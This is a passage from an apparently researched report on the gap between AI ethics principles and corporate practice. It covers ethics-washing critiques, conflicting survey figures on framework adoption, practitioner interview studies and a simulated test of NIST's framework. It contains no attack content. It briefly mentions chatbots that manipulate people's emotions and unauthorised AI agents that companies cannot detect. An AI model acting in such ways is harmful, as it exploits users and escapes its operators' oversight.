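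Meyer and Rowan wrote mainly about organizations like schools and hospitals, so their argument applies to AI companies only by analogy. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, reviews four decades of research in this tradition and still lists the causal relationships among its main concepts as unexamined. The usual account also assumes that policymakers want organizations to change their practices and don't notice when they only adopt policies. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions this assumption. If a government mainly wanted an announcement from Paris, it got one on 9 November, even if no company changes anything.

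### Is it ethics washing?

Critics call this ethics washing, which means using ethical statements to improve a reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argued that "ethics" had become a new label for industry self-regulation, attractive to governments that couldn't or wouldn't regulate. He proposed minimum conditions for taking such commitments seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight and a clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law.

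In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), Luke Munn went further and called AI principles meaningless, because people can interpret words like "fairness" however they want; isolated, because the industry and the education of its engineers largely neglect ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. The inventories support the first and third complaints, since the documents disagree on what their shared words mean and few include a way to enforce their principles.

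The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group, where he was assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as the scoring of citizens by the state. After the group published its guidelines in 2019, he wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The voluntary guidelines didn't prevent regulation in the end. The EU AI Act, whose drafters drew on them, now bans social scoring. But the Act came five years after the guidelines, and a company that disliked regulation would have welcomed the delay. It is hard to know how much of that delay, if any, the guidelines caused.

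Elettra Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), accepts that companies misuse ethics but objects to critics who conclude that ethics itself is worthless. Accusing a company of ethics washing is itself an ethical judgement. She argues that both the companies and these critics treat ethics as a tool of corporate strategy, when moral philosophy is also a way to work out whether a policy is justified.

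A more practical reply is that staff and critics can hold a company to its stated principles. In August 2018 a letter about Dragonfly, a planned censored search engine for China, circulated inside Google and reached the public through the press. The employees who signed it used the company's new AI principles to make their complaint, but concluded that the principles alone were not enough, since the project had gone ahead with them in place. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and human rights groups could point to the exact commitment that had disappeared only because the pledge was specific. It is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise merely to be "beneficial".

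The charge also assumes that companies intend to deceive, which outsiders can rarely prove. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without company-wide coordination, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. The multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues assessed had a charter for all its units and no finished system for checking them, which could look like ethics washing from outside. But the company also started the assessment that exposed this problem, which would have been unwise if it only wanted a façade.

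Meyer and Rowan also thought that ceremony could be sincere. People who publicly commit to a formal policy often work informally to make things turn out well, partly to avoid embarrassment. This would be a benefit of publishing principles that a survey or a count of documents would miss.

### Why more testing may not be enough

Testing can increase while the problem gets worse. Suppose *n* new frameworks appear each year and evaluators test *t* of them, so the tested share is *t*/*n*. The numbers below are invented.

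| | Frameworks published a year | Frameworks tested a year | Tested share | Untested after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow publication | 60 | 3 | 5% | 285 |
| Fast publication | 150 | 6 | 4% | 720 |

In the second case, evaluators test twice as many frameworks, but two and a half times as many are published, so the share tested falls. Evaluators would have to test 7.5 frameworks a year to keep it at 5%. Someone could accurately report either that testing has doubled or that a smaller share of frameworks gets tested.

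The model wrongly treats every framework as equally worth testing. If nearly all companies used the same six frameworks and evaluators tested those six, a tested share of 4% would be fine. The same share would be much worse if evaluators mostly tested frameworks they had written themselves and nobody else used. In the model, the share rises if people test more or publish less. Funders can pay for more tests, but hardly anyone has an incentive to publish less.

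### Two fields with the same problem

Psychologists have a similar habit with scales, the sets of questions they use to measure things like anxiety or self-esteem. *Psychological Measures Aren't Toothbrushes* (Elson et al., 2023) reported that researchers use most measures only once or twice. The title refers to an old joke that psychologists treat theories like toothbrushes because none of them wants to use anyone else's.

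Scales for the same condition can also differ greatly. When Eiko Fried compared seven common depression scales in 2017, he found 52 different symptoms, 40% of which appeared in only one scale. Two studies of depression may therefore measure rather different things.

As one remedy, Elson and colleagues proposed another set of guidelines, called SOBER, which are meant to get researchers to standardise their measures and reuse them. Funders had more power to enforce standardisation. In 2020 the US National Institute of Mental Health and the British charity Wellcome announced that researchers they funded would have to use a small common set of questionnaires. Patalay and Fried objected in *Prescribing Measures* (2021) that the chosen questionnaires had known weaknesses, and that a mandate could discourage people from developing better ones. The same could happen with AI if a regulator or a large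 funder settled on one framework before anyone had tested it.

Implementation science is an even closer comparison, because it studies how to get proven treatments into routine care, healthcare's version of the principles-to-practice gap. Strifler and colleagues (2018) reviewed 596 studies on cancer and other chronic diseases, which used 159 different theories, models and frameworks. Of these, 60% appeared in only one study and 95% in five or fewer. The true rate of reuse is probably even lower, because the review couldn't include frameworks that nobody had used. These figures don't show what share of the frameworks anyone had tested.

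In 2009 Damschroder and colleagues tried to consolidate this field by combining overlapping ideas from earlier theories into the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR), which became one of the field's best-known frameworks. But when Kirk and colleagues (2016) looked at 429 articles that cited CFIR, they found only 26 empirical studies that had used it in a meaningful way. Others built tools to help researchers choose among the existing theories, but people kept writing new ones. Legara and colleagues' paper on the Philippine school systems discusses CFIR as one of the earlier frameworks that IAR improves on.

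## How many organisations say they follow a framework, and how far can the figures be trusted?

In surveys published in 2026, between 87% and 98% of large organisations reported having principles or policies for AI. Researchers who instead searched the public documents of almost 3,000 companies found that only 13% aligned their AI strategy with a formal framework. Both results can be accurate, because they describe different companies and measure different things.

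### What executives report

The survey that Stanford HAI runs with McKinsey is useful because it has asked some questions twice. The share of organisations without any responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the 2025 round covered about 500 organisations and ran from December 2025 to January 2026. The respondents, none of whom were from China, were responsible for or had expertise in AI governance, risk management or AI investment.

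The figure fell by 13 percentage points, whereas chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four if both rounds had used random samples. But nothing suggests that the samples were random, and the two rounds may have reached different kinds of company. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that the 2024 round covered more than 750 business leaders in 38 countries. If the 2025 round included a larger share of banks, which tend to score higher, the figure could have improved without any company writing a policy.

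The question was also odd because it was about the impact of RAI policies, yet "have not implemented RAI policies" was one of the answers, alongside others like "increased customer trust". Another 20% of respondents chose "none" or "no significant impact", so more than a fifth of the organisations that did have policies had apparently noticed no effect.

Respondents also said which rules influenced their decisions about responsible AI. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, came first at 60%, followed by the EU AI Act at 43%, ISO/IEC 42001 at 36% and NIST's framework at 33%. The ISO and NIST options were new in 2025, so neither has earlier figures for comparison. The share citing the OECD AI Principles fell from 21% to 16%. A company could be influenced by ISO/IEC 42001 without meeting any of its requirements, so these figures don't show how many companies comply.

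The most common obstacles to putting responsible AI into practice were gaps in knowledge and training (59%, up from 51%), limited budgets or other resources (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). Only 14% cited a lack of support from executives, although some respondents may have been executives themselves.

McKinsey also scores each organisation's maturity. At level 1, an organisation has developed basic responsible AI practices, and at level 2 it is integrating them into its work. At level 3, all the necessary practices are in place, and at level 4 they are comprehensive, proactive and fully operational. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3, so the typical organisation is still at the integrating stage. Asia-Pacific averaged 2.5, Europe 2.3, and North America and Latin America 2.2 each. Only about a third of organisations reached level 3 in strategy, governance or the control of AI agents.

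Small changes in these scores are weak evidence of real change, because McKinsey added the control of AI agents to its model between the rounds and the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. The regional figures are also hard to reconcile. McKinsey gave the United States 2.4 in the earlier round, while Stanford HAI gives North America 2.1 for that year. Both can be right only if the region's other respondents scored far lower, or if the two organisations calculated their averages differently.

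More worryingly, the same survey found that the share of organisations actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22%, even as more organisations adopted policies. The share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Fairness appears in most of the principle sets that Jobin and colleagues collected, but inaccuracy makes a company lose money more directly, for example when its chatbot quotes the wrong price.

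The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published another survey in September, covering 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies valued above $1 billion. According to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 98% had a formal AI governance policy. But 26% said their company couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. With 202 respondents, the 47% figure has a margin of error of about seven points, but it is more believable than the 98% because executives have little reason to invent an embarrassing admission.

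The American Arbitration Association's AAA-ICDR Institute surveyed 500 senior legal and business leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. *The AI Governance Gap* reports that 87% said their organisations had formal principles or policies for AI, but only 22% said these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% described good structures with inconsistent execution, and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice. Respondents were judging their own organisations, so the survey doesn't establish that 22% of policies work.

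The two surveys' figures on resources may be compatible, because the surveys asked different questions. The Association asked which factor most separates effective governance from ineffective governance, and 6% of respondents picked adequate resources. McKinsey let people choose several obstacles, and 48% named budgets as a main one. A shortage of money could hold back half of all companies without being the biggest problem at many of them.

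### An older survey that separated plans from practice

Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) tried to measure policy and practice separately in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. The team, from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. They scored each organisation twice on a five-level scale, once for organisational measures such as governance and training, and once for operational measures, meaning specific steps to reduce the risks of AI systems. For organisational measures, 9% reached the top level, compared with 0.8% for operational measures, and none reached it for both.

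Reuel and colleagues conclude that organisations may look better prepared than they are. This is plausible, but part of the gap between organisational and operational scores comes from how they were calculated. An organisational answer could earn 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, so a half-built process received some credit. An operational measure earned 100 points if it was fully in place and nothing otherwise. A company that had partly introduced all ten of its relevant measures would therefore get an operational score of zero, the same as a company that had done nothing. It would have to complete nine of the ten to reach the top level, which starts at 87.5 points.

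Companies could also get a higher operational score by overlooking risks, because the score covered only the risks that respondents had named as relevant. A company that named one risk and dealt with it fully would score 100, while a company that named five and dealt with four would score about 80. Companies that named more risks tended to score lower. Reuel and colleagues suggest this is because more risks make the work more complicated, but the scoring rule could produce the same result.

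### What companies publish

For Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), the AI Company Data Initiative relied mostly on documents. Researchers collected annual reports, privacy policies, governance web pages and similar material from 2,972 companies. A large language model then used these to fill in a questionnaire for each company. The model was told to record only what the documents explicitly stated, and it marked anything ambiguous as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct the results or add their own answers.

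*Responsible AI in practice*, by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reports in both its key statistics and its main text that 13% of companies align with a formal AI governance framework. One page gives the share as 28.7% but adds that nearly nine in ten companies don't commit to any framework, which is only consistent with 13%. Other figures in the report also support 13%. It puts the share of companies with an AI strategy or guidelines at 43.7%, and about 27% of those adhere to a framework, or about 12% of all companies. The 28.7% was probably a copying error, because the same number appears nine pages later as the share of companies with impact assessments that also have a policy on human oversight. The report's launch page rounds the 13% down to one in ten.

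Even the 13% figure is generous, because it counts internal schemes and the EU AI Act, which is a law, as frameworks. Of the companies that cited a framework, 43.6% cited something outside the researchers' list of well-known ones, often an internal scheme, and 53% cited the Act. Only 12% cited NIST's framework and 10% the ISO/IEC standards on AI, or roughly 46 and 39 of the 2,972 companies. In McKinsey's survey, about a third of organisations said that each of these two influenced them.

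| Source | Evidence | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neely, on EY's September survey | 202 decision-makers at large US public companies | A formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | About 500 organisations, none in China | Any responsible AI policy | 89% |
| AAA-ICDR Institute | 500 senior leaders | Formal principles or policies | 87% |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Mostly public documents from 2,972 companies | An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
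| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | The same documents | Alignment with a formal framework | 13% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the difference comes from which companies were sampled. EY surveyed only large US public companies. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also favoured large companies, but spread their sample across 11 sectors and aimed to take about 40% of it from emerging and frontier markets. In their sample, 34.4% of communications companies cited a framework, compared with 26.6% in information technology and 2.9% in energy. Even the communications companies were far below 87%, so sampling can't explain most of the gap.

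Surveys can also overstate adoption because companies with an AI policy may be more likely to reply. They are more likely to have someone who runs the policy, and that person is more likely to qualify for a survey on AI governance and complete it. Suppose 1,000 companies receive a questionnaire and half have a policy. If 20% of the companies with a policy reply but only 5% of the others do, the replies will come from 100 companies with a policy and 25 without, and the reported adoption rate will be 80%. Reuel and colleagues deliberately made a similar selection by focusing on companies that had identified specific AI risks or expected regulation within five years.

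Respondents may also describe their employers too favourably. Reuel and colleagues list this tendency, known as social desirability bias, among the limitations of their survey, and they kept responses anonymous to reduce it. Even anonymously, though, a head of AI governance may sincerely overrate a programme they built.

"Policy" is a much broader term than "framework". A one-page memo forbidding staff from pasting customer data into a chatbot might count as a formal AI policy in EY's survey, but it wouldn't count as alignment with a formal framework. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's data, broadening the question from a framework to any AI strategy or guidelines raises the share from 13% to 43.7%, using the same companies and documents.

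Small differences in wording affect answers to questions about harm even more. In McKinsey's survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. In EY's survey of September 2026, 36% had experienced one with material negative effects. In a survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries, EY (2025) found that 99% of organisations had lost money from AI-related risks. Real differences in harm are very unlikely to explain this twelvefold gap between the lowest and highest figures. "Losses from AI-related risks" can cover many things nobody would report as an incident, such as the cost of a failed project.

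The remaining difference is between what companies do privately and what they publish. Many companies keep their internal policies confidential, so the Initiative would usually find no evidence of them unless the company volunteered it. Reuel and colleagues found that 45.5% of organisations reported an AI ethics board or equivalent, while the Initiative found an AI ethics committee at 3.8%. The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain a twelvefold gap. Some of the missing boards presumably exist but don't appear in annual reports, while others may be only a meeting that a survey respondent counted as a board.

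The 13% and 98% figures can't be treated as the minimum and maximum share of companies that follow an outside framework. The 13% could include companies that name the EU AI Act in their annual reports but do nothing about it, and the 98% comes from EY, which asked about something else.

### Who pays for the surveys

Several of these surveys come from firms that sell help with AI governance. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023), for example, is a page advertising the firm's AI accountability services. A consultancy benefits most from finding that nearly everyone has a policy but few have made it work, because companies without a policy will feel behind and those with one will worry that it isn't enough. The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton found that 78% of nearly 1,000 US business leaders lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within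 90 days. In the Association's survey, 72% of organisations had sought outside guidance on AI governance or planned to.

The problem is more visible in how the firms interpret their numbers than in the numbers themselves. McKinsey found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were more mature and more likely to see a sizeable gain in earnings from AI, and concluded that such spending is a "key enabler" of value. But larger companies planned to spend more. Among organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most of those with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Large companies also have more data and more engineers, which could produce both the maturity and the earnings. EY reported in 2025 that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to see improvements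 in revenue growth, but this doesn't show that the monitoring caused the improvements.

Organisations that study disclosure also have interests. The Thomson Reuters Foundation invites investors to join the Initiative and encourages companies to complete its survey, so finding that companies disclose too little helps justify the project. ISS-Corporate, which analysed company disclosures up to 2025 and also judged that AI governance was at an early stage, sells governance services to companies. The Initiative did publish enough of its method for outsiders to see why its number is so low. EY's and McKinsey's summaries give much less detail about how they found their respondents.

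### Endorsement, and a little evidence of use

Almost all these figures measure endorsement. The 13% is the share of companies that publicly endorse a framework, while the 87% to 98% is the share whose executives say some policy exists. A company can count towards either figure without having applied the framework or policy to an AI system.

The figures drop quickly when surveys ask narrower questions that are closer to actual use. In the Association's survey, 72% of organisations applied governance while developing and testing AI, but only 37% did so when deciding whether a system was ready to deploy. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a poll of technology executives, found that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026)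 reports that, in a December survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, 6% said they could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them. These figures are still self-reported, but respondents are less likely to say yes by mistake when asked about a particular control than when asked whether they have a policy.

Surveys are much weaker evidence that responsible AI policies work. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 25% of respondents credited these policies with reducing the number of incidents, up from 17%. Yet the share of organisations reporting any incident stayed at 8%, and among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The policies may have prevented other incidents, but respondents could only guess what would have happened without them.

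In EY's September survey, 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and Neely writes that these reviews then changed deployment decisions. If so, the reviews had the same effect as the lender's model card in July. But EY sells assurance, and the figure doesn't show whether the companies' ordinary testing would have caught the same problems.

Neely suggests that executives ask when a review last changed a deployment decision at their company. Survey researchers could ask the same question and request the date and the paperwork. Many companies might struggle to answer, since only 22% of the Association's respondents were very confident they could give a regulator, an auditor or a court enough evidence of their AI governance decisions.

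## What do practitioners do with frameworks, and what gets in the way?

The engineers, designers and product managers who build a company's AI systems are better placed than its executives to say how its AI policy is applied. Researchers have been interviewing these practitioners since about 2019. In the more recent studies, more of them report using responsible AI tools, but they describe much the same obstacles as before. They lack knowledge, time and authority, and the guidance is too general for the task.

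### A review of 161 studies

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only papers that gathered evidence from practitioners, which ruled out those that merely proposed a toolkit. The search ended in August 2025.

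In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Those who tested for bias usually did so because they personally cared or because the public had complained. Many developers had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them. In studies from 2023 on, more participants held dedicated responsible AI jobs, more described an established testing procedure, and more already used toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn. Some employers judged staff partly on how well they documented their work.

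The best evidence of change comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Most other comparisons are between different people, interviewed by different teams. In 2019 researchers would have struggled to recruit responsible AI specialists because few companies employed them, but by 2024 they could fill a study with them. Some of the reported rise in use could therefore come from a change in who researchers interviewed.

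The review also depends heavily on what people say about their own work. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants, while only three papers reported observing people in their workplace. Controlled experiments were even rarer. The participants were mostly Western: 130 papers included people from the United States, 62 included people from the UK or elsewhere in Europe, and nine included people from Asia. (Another passage of the review puts the US share at 38%, which doesn't fit with 130 papers out of 161.)

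Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. They report that use of some toolkits is rising, and Microsoft makes one of them. But they often criticize companies, so it would be hard to call the review an advertisement.

A more serious problem is that most of the studies are about older predictive systems, such as models that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI and call for research inside companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

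### The same checklist, four years apart

Two studies of a fairness checklist illustrate the reported change and how thin the evidence for it can be. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fairness work at these companies was mostly improvised. Employees often noticed a problem by chance and discussed it with whoever sat nearby. One participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for raising concerns, and others worried that doing so would hurt their careers.

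Many participants hoped that a checklist would make raising concerns a normal part of the job. The researchers worked with them to design one that covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to monitoring after launch. It prompts teams to consider which groups a system could harm and how, but has no numerical targets, because some participants feared that teams would game them.

The researchers had reason to be careful, because misuse of checklists contributed to a series of airline crashes in the 1980s. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own routines. Pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions.

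Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations to adapt the same fairness checklist. Participants wanted to add items on health privacy law, regroup the list by theme, or attach it to their teams' existing privacy reviews. Deng and colleagues call this a notable shift, because practitioners were now customising checklists that earlier teams had rarely built into their daily work.

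That is too generous, because only four of the 13 interviewees had ever used a checklist for AI fairness or ethics. The rest described what they would do when researchers asked them to, in an interview of about an hour. The 2020 study set out to design a checklist rather than count how many teams used one, so the two studies can't establish a trend. Two of the review's authors, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, worked on both checklist studies.

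One of the four experienced users manages data scientists at a health consultancy, where the team usually adapts its checklist in a meeting at the start of a project. If somebody later asks why a model includes patients' race, the team can point to that discussion and explain that it needs the data to measure unequal effects. The manager considered this use of the framework one of the most valuable parts of the process.

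### Missing knowledge and misused tools

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do this work well. Fairness toolkits, for example, offer many metrics that define fairness differently.

Suppose the lender from earlier sections receives 100 applications from people under 60, of whom 80 would repay a loan, and 100 from people over 60, of whom 50 would. Its model approves 64 of the 80 and 40 of the 50, and rejects everyone else. The equal opportunity metric compares approval rates among the people who would repay. Both groups get 80%, so the model looks fair. Disparate impact compares approval rates among all applicants, which are 64% for younger people and 40% for older people, so the model looks much worse. Both calculations are correct. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether the difference in repayment is a fair basis for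 lending, which software can't calculate.

Interview studies from 2021 to 2025 found practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits but didn't understand differences like this one. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many applied every metric a toolkit offered without knowing what each meant, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. The lender's team could do the same by reporting the two 80% figures and leaving out the others, perhaps sincerely believing that the model is fair.

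Another mistake is to delete sensitive information. Participants in a 2022 study led by Deng tried to remove bias by dropping people's sex from the data. But a model can often infer sex from other details, such as job history, and without that column, a team can't easily check whether the model treats women worse.

Interpretability tools, which show what influenced a model's prediction, cause similar trouble. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour. Deng and colleagues list more cases of misplaced trust from 2023 to 2025, so the problem persisted as the tools became more common. Misreading a test may leave a team worse off than never running it, because without the test the team would at least know it had no evidence.

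Documentation templates can also mislead people. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that filled in a template for one dataset and then adapted that version for another dataset it believed to be similar. The first version lacked sections that were highly relevant to the second dataset, and the team left them out again.

Knowledge also gets lost between professions. Engineers struggle to explain fairness tests to business managers, and lawyers and ethicists struggle to turn policies into instructions for engineers. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found practitioners taking on "bridging" roles outside their job descriptions to translate abstract ideas about fairness for colleagues. This helps, but depends on people volunteering for extra work.

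### Time, staff and authority

More than 120 papers also report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. Researchers have made this complaint since the research began. Holstein and colleagues found in 2019 that teams often dealt with bias only after someone outside the company reported it. Rakova and colleagues, among others, found in 2021 that the people responsible for this work tended to have insecure positions.

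In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues explained why ethics staff at technology companies had little influence. The companies organised work around product launches and rewarded what they could measure, which put ethics at a disadvantage. They also reorganised teams so often that ethics staff lost the contacts they depended on. As a result, an employee who raised a concern took on personal risk.

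People who test for bias often run short of time, because the product team sets the launch date and they have to fit their work into the days that remain. Practitioners in several recent studies said this limited them to superficial tests. The problem tends to be worse at startups, because they are struggling to survive and have no team dedicated to this work.

Money was the most frequent problem that Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025) identified in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, a study based on 11 interviews and a workshop in Switzerland. Companies often had no budget for responsible AI or underestimated its cost. One interviewee admitted that a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for ways around a check that threatened it.

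Another obstacle is unclear authority over decisions, which more money wouldn't fix. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article based on interviews with over 20 AI leaders and executives, identifies accountability as the most stubborn problem. The teams that built a model sometimes ran its fairness assessment themselves, and staff trained in reducing bias often lacked the influence to stop a project. The multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues assessed often had no single route for escalating concerns about a high-risk project. Its business units might deal with an incident internally without the rest of the group learning from it.

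Participants in the 2024 checklist study had the same difficulty. Several wanted someone to approve completed items, but most didn't think their organisation had anyone with enough expertise to do so. One product manager didn't know who had the authority to decide whether a system should go ahead after a fairness test found a problem. A data scientist at such a company could complete the checklist, find that the model works poorly for older customers, and have nobody to take the result to.

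Staff can win support by pointing, for example, to upcoming regulation or to customers who are asking for more transparent systems. The review also found that dedicated roles have slightly eased the staff shortage, although responsible AI teams are still much smaller than product development teams.

### Guidance that is too general

Over 100 papers report that frameworks are too abstract for the work at hand. For example, one item on the fairness checklist is about who a system will give power to or take power from. One participant in the 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues loved the question but expected coworkers to ask what they should do about it. Somebody has to turn the question into tasks, assign them and set deadlines, and Madaio and colleagues found that employers rarely recognise this as work.

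More specific tools don't necessarily solve the problem. The multinational's technical teams had software for testing fairness and explaining predictions, but they often couldn't tell which metrics mattered for a particular system. A data scientist at a financial institution told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that the team had an open-source fairness toolkit but didn't use it, because they had no guidance on when or how to use it and it didn't fit their existing process. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) had already warned that practitioners may misuse or ignore tools that clash with their workflows and incentives.

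A general tool can also miss the problem. Most fairness toolkits examine a model's predictions, but the bias may have entered earlier, when workers labelled the training data. Many toolkits were built for systems that sort cases into categories, such as approve and reject, and help little with a chatbot that manipulates people's emotions. The obstacles also differ by sector. A bank may face legal limits on collecting the demographic data that a fairness test needs, while a hospital may be unable to share patient data with the outside doctors it wants to consult.

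One remedy is to write guidance for particular jobs, preferably with the people who do them. Nineteen of the 161 papers propose this kind of guidance. For example, Wang and colleagues worked with 10 practitioners to design Farsight, which helps people spot possible harms while they are building a prototype with a language model. But guidance can become too specific, which is why the 2020 checklist has no numerical targets.

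This remedy also adds to the number of frameworks. One Swiss interviewee complained about the "real proliferation of principles and manifestos" and the difficulty of saying what they mean in daily work. Viganò and colleagues responded with a new framework, which sorts obstacles by how far a company can control and observe them. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also proposes one, called SHARP. Both could be useful, but the teams in these studies already lacked time to apply the frameworks they had.

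### A stress test of the NIST framework

If lack of knowledge were the main obstacle, a framework should work well for people who understand it perfectly. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined this idea using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, rather than human participants, play four employees of a consumer lender: a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and a "system owner", who represented the staff closest to the AI system.

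Each simulated employee received the framework and one of three problems:

- The lender has made a borderline decision against an applicant and can't justify it well.
- Lending patterns suggest worse treatment of a legally protected group, but the cause is unclear and so is who should answer for it.
- Staff have drifted away from the intended way of using the system and rely on it too much.

Each problem had two versions. In one, the lender used a conventional model to score applicants' risk. In the other, it used an assistant built on a language model to help underwriters, the employees who assess loan applications. Five runs of each combination produced 120 responses, which a language model then scored.

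All 120 responses showed an understanding of the role, turned the framework into suitable tasks and identified who was responsible for what. The scorer then judged whether these tasks would create "governance value", meaning they would improve the organisation's ability to notice problems, make decisions or correct mistakes.

| Simulated role | Responses with governance value |
|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 of 30 |
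| Business-line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

The executives could connect a warning to a decision, such as suspending the system, paying for a fix or accepting the remaining risk. The middle managers and system owners produced sensible monitoring routines and documentation, but these often didn't reach anyone who could act on them.

Reducing risk was harder still, and only 22 responses described a convincing way to make harm less likely or less severe, 17 for the scoring model and five for the assistant. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that somebody can monitor and change. The assistant affects which facts an underwriter notices and how they justify a decision, so the risk may lie in working habits that changing the software would not fix. None of the 20 responses about staff relying too much on the assistant got full marks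 for reducing risk, although most recognised the kind of problem.

Simons and Broniatowski conclude that frameworks depend on authority they can't create. A system owner can follow NIST's framework and escalate a problem, but the framework can't make an executive listen or give the owner the power to pause the system. Where that authority is missing, an organisation can hold the meetings and fill in the documents while its decisions stay the same.

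The argument is more convincing than the experiment. Work counted as having governance value only if it connected to someone with the power to act, so a simulated executive started much closer to a full score than a simulated system owner. The large difference between roles therefore comes partly from the scoring. The very small p-values show that GPT-5.5 responded consistently, not that real employees would behave this way. Simons and Broniatowski don't claim to predict real behaviour, and they want to repeat the test with people.

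The simulation was probably too easy in one respect, because its characters knew exactly who could make each decision, while practitioners in the checklist study didn't. The interviews with those practitioners are better evidence than the simulation that authority is a problem.

Senior leaders have the opposite difficulty, according to interviews by the Institute of Business Ethics and its partner Acteon. *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (CHECKpoint eLearning, 2026) reports that the leaders struggled to see how individual employees were using generative AI, and that some had no clear way to check. Many also said that their organisations put little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI's output. The announcement doesn't give the number of interviews, and the study concerns people using AI rather than building it. Still, the findings fit the argument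 that the people with the authority are often not the ones with the information.

### Progress or ceremony?

An optimist could argue that complaints about tools are partly a sign of progress, since people have to know about a fairness toolkit before they can complain that it fits badly into their workflow. Companies now employ people to do work that volunteers used to do between other tasks. On this view, we should expect those employees to find many problems at first because the profession is young.

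A pessimist would reply that practitioners described the same obstacles in 2019 and 2025, despite the new roles and documents. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts this pattern. Practitioners worry that their work is turning into box-ticking, and Deng and colleagues suggest that such symbolic compliance may already be emerging.

The counts of papers don't show how common an obstacle is among practitioners, since one that came up in more than 120 papers could have affected most of the people in each study or only a few. Interviews may also overstate obstacles, because interviewers often ask about challenges and employees in almost any department will say they need more time and staff. The evidence for rising use may overstate use, because researchers tend to recruit participants through their own contacts and through groups interested in AI fairness, where users of these tools are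 easiest to find.

Practitioners' use of frameworks has probably grown, at least among the mostly Western practitioners whom researchers reach, although nobody has measured by how much. The evidence suggests that frameworks still have limited authority within companies. Several recent studies describe new oversight committees, and some companies now set risk thresholds that a system must meet before launch. But the review also finds that formal boards for reviewing algorithms are still fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to the teams building the product.

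## What do published model documents reveal about use?

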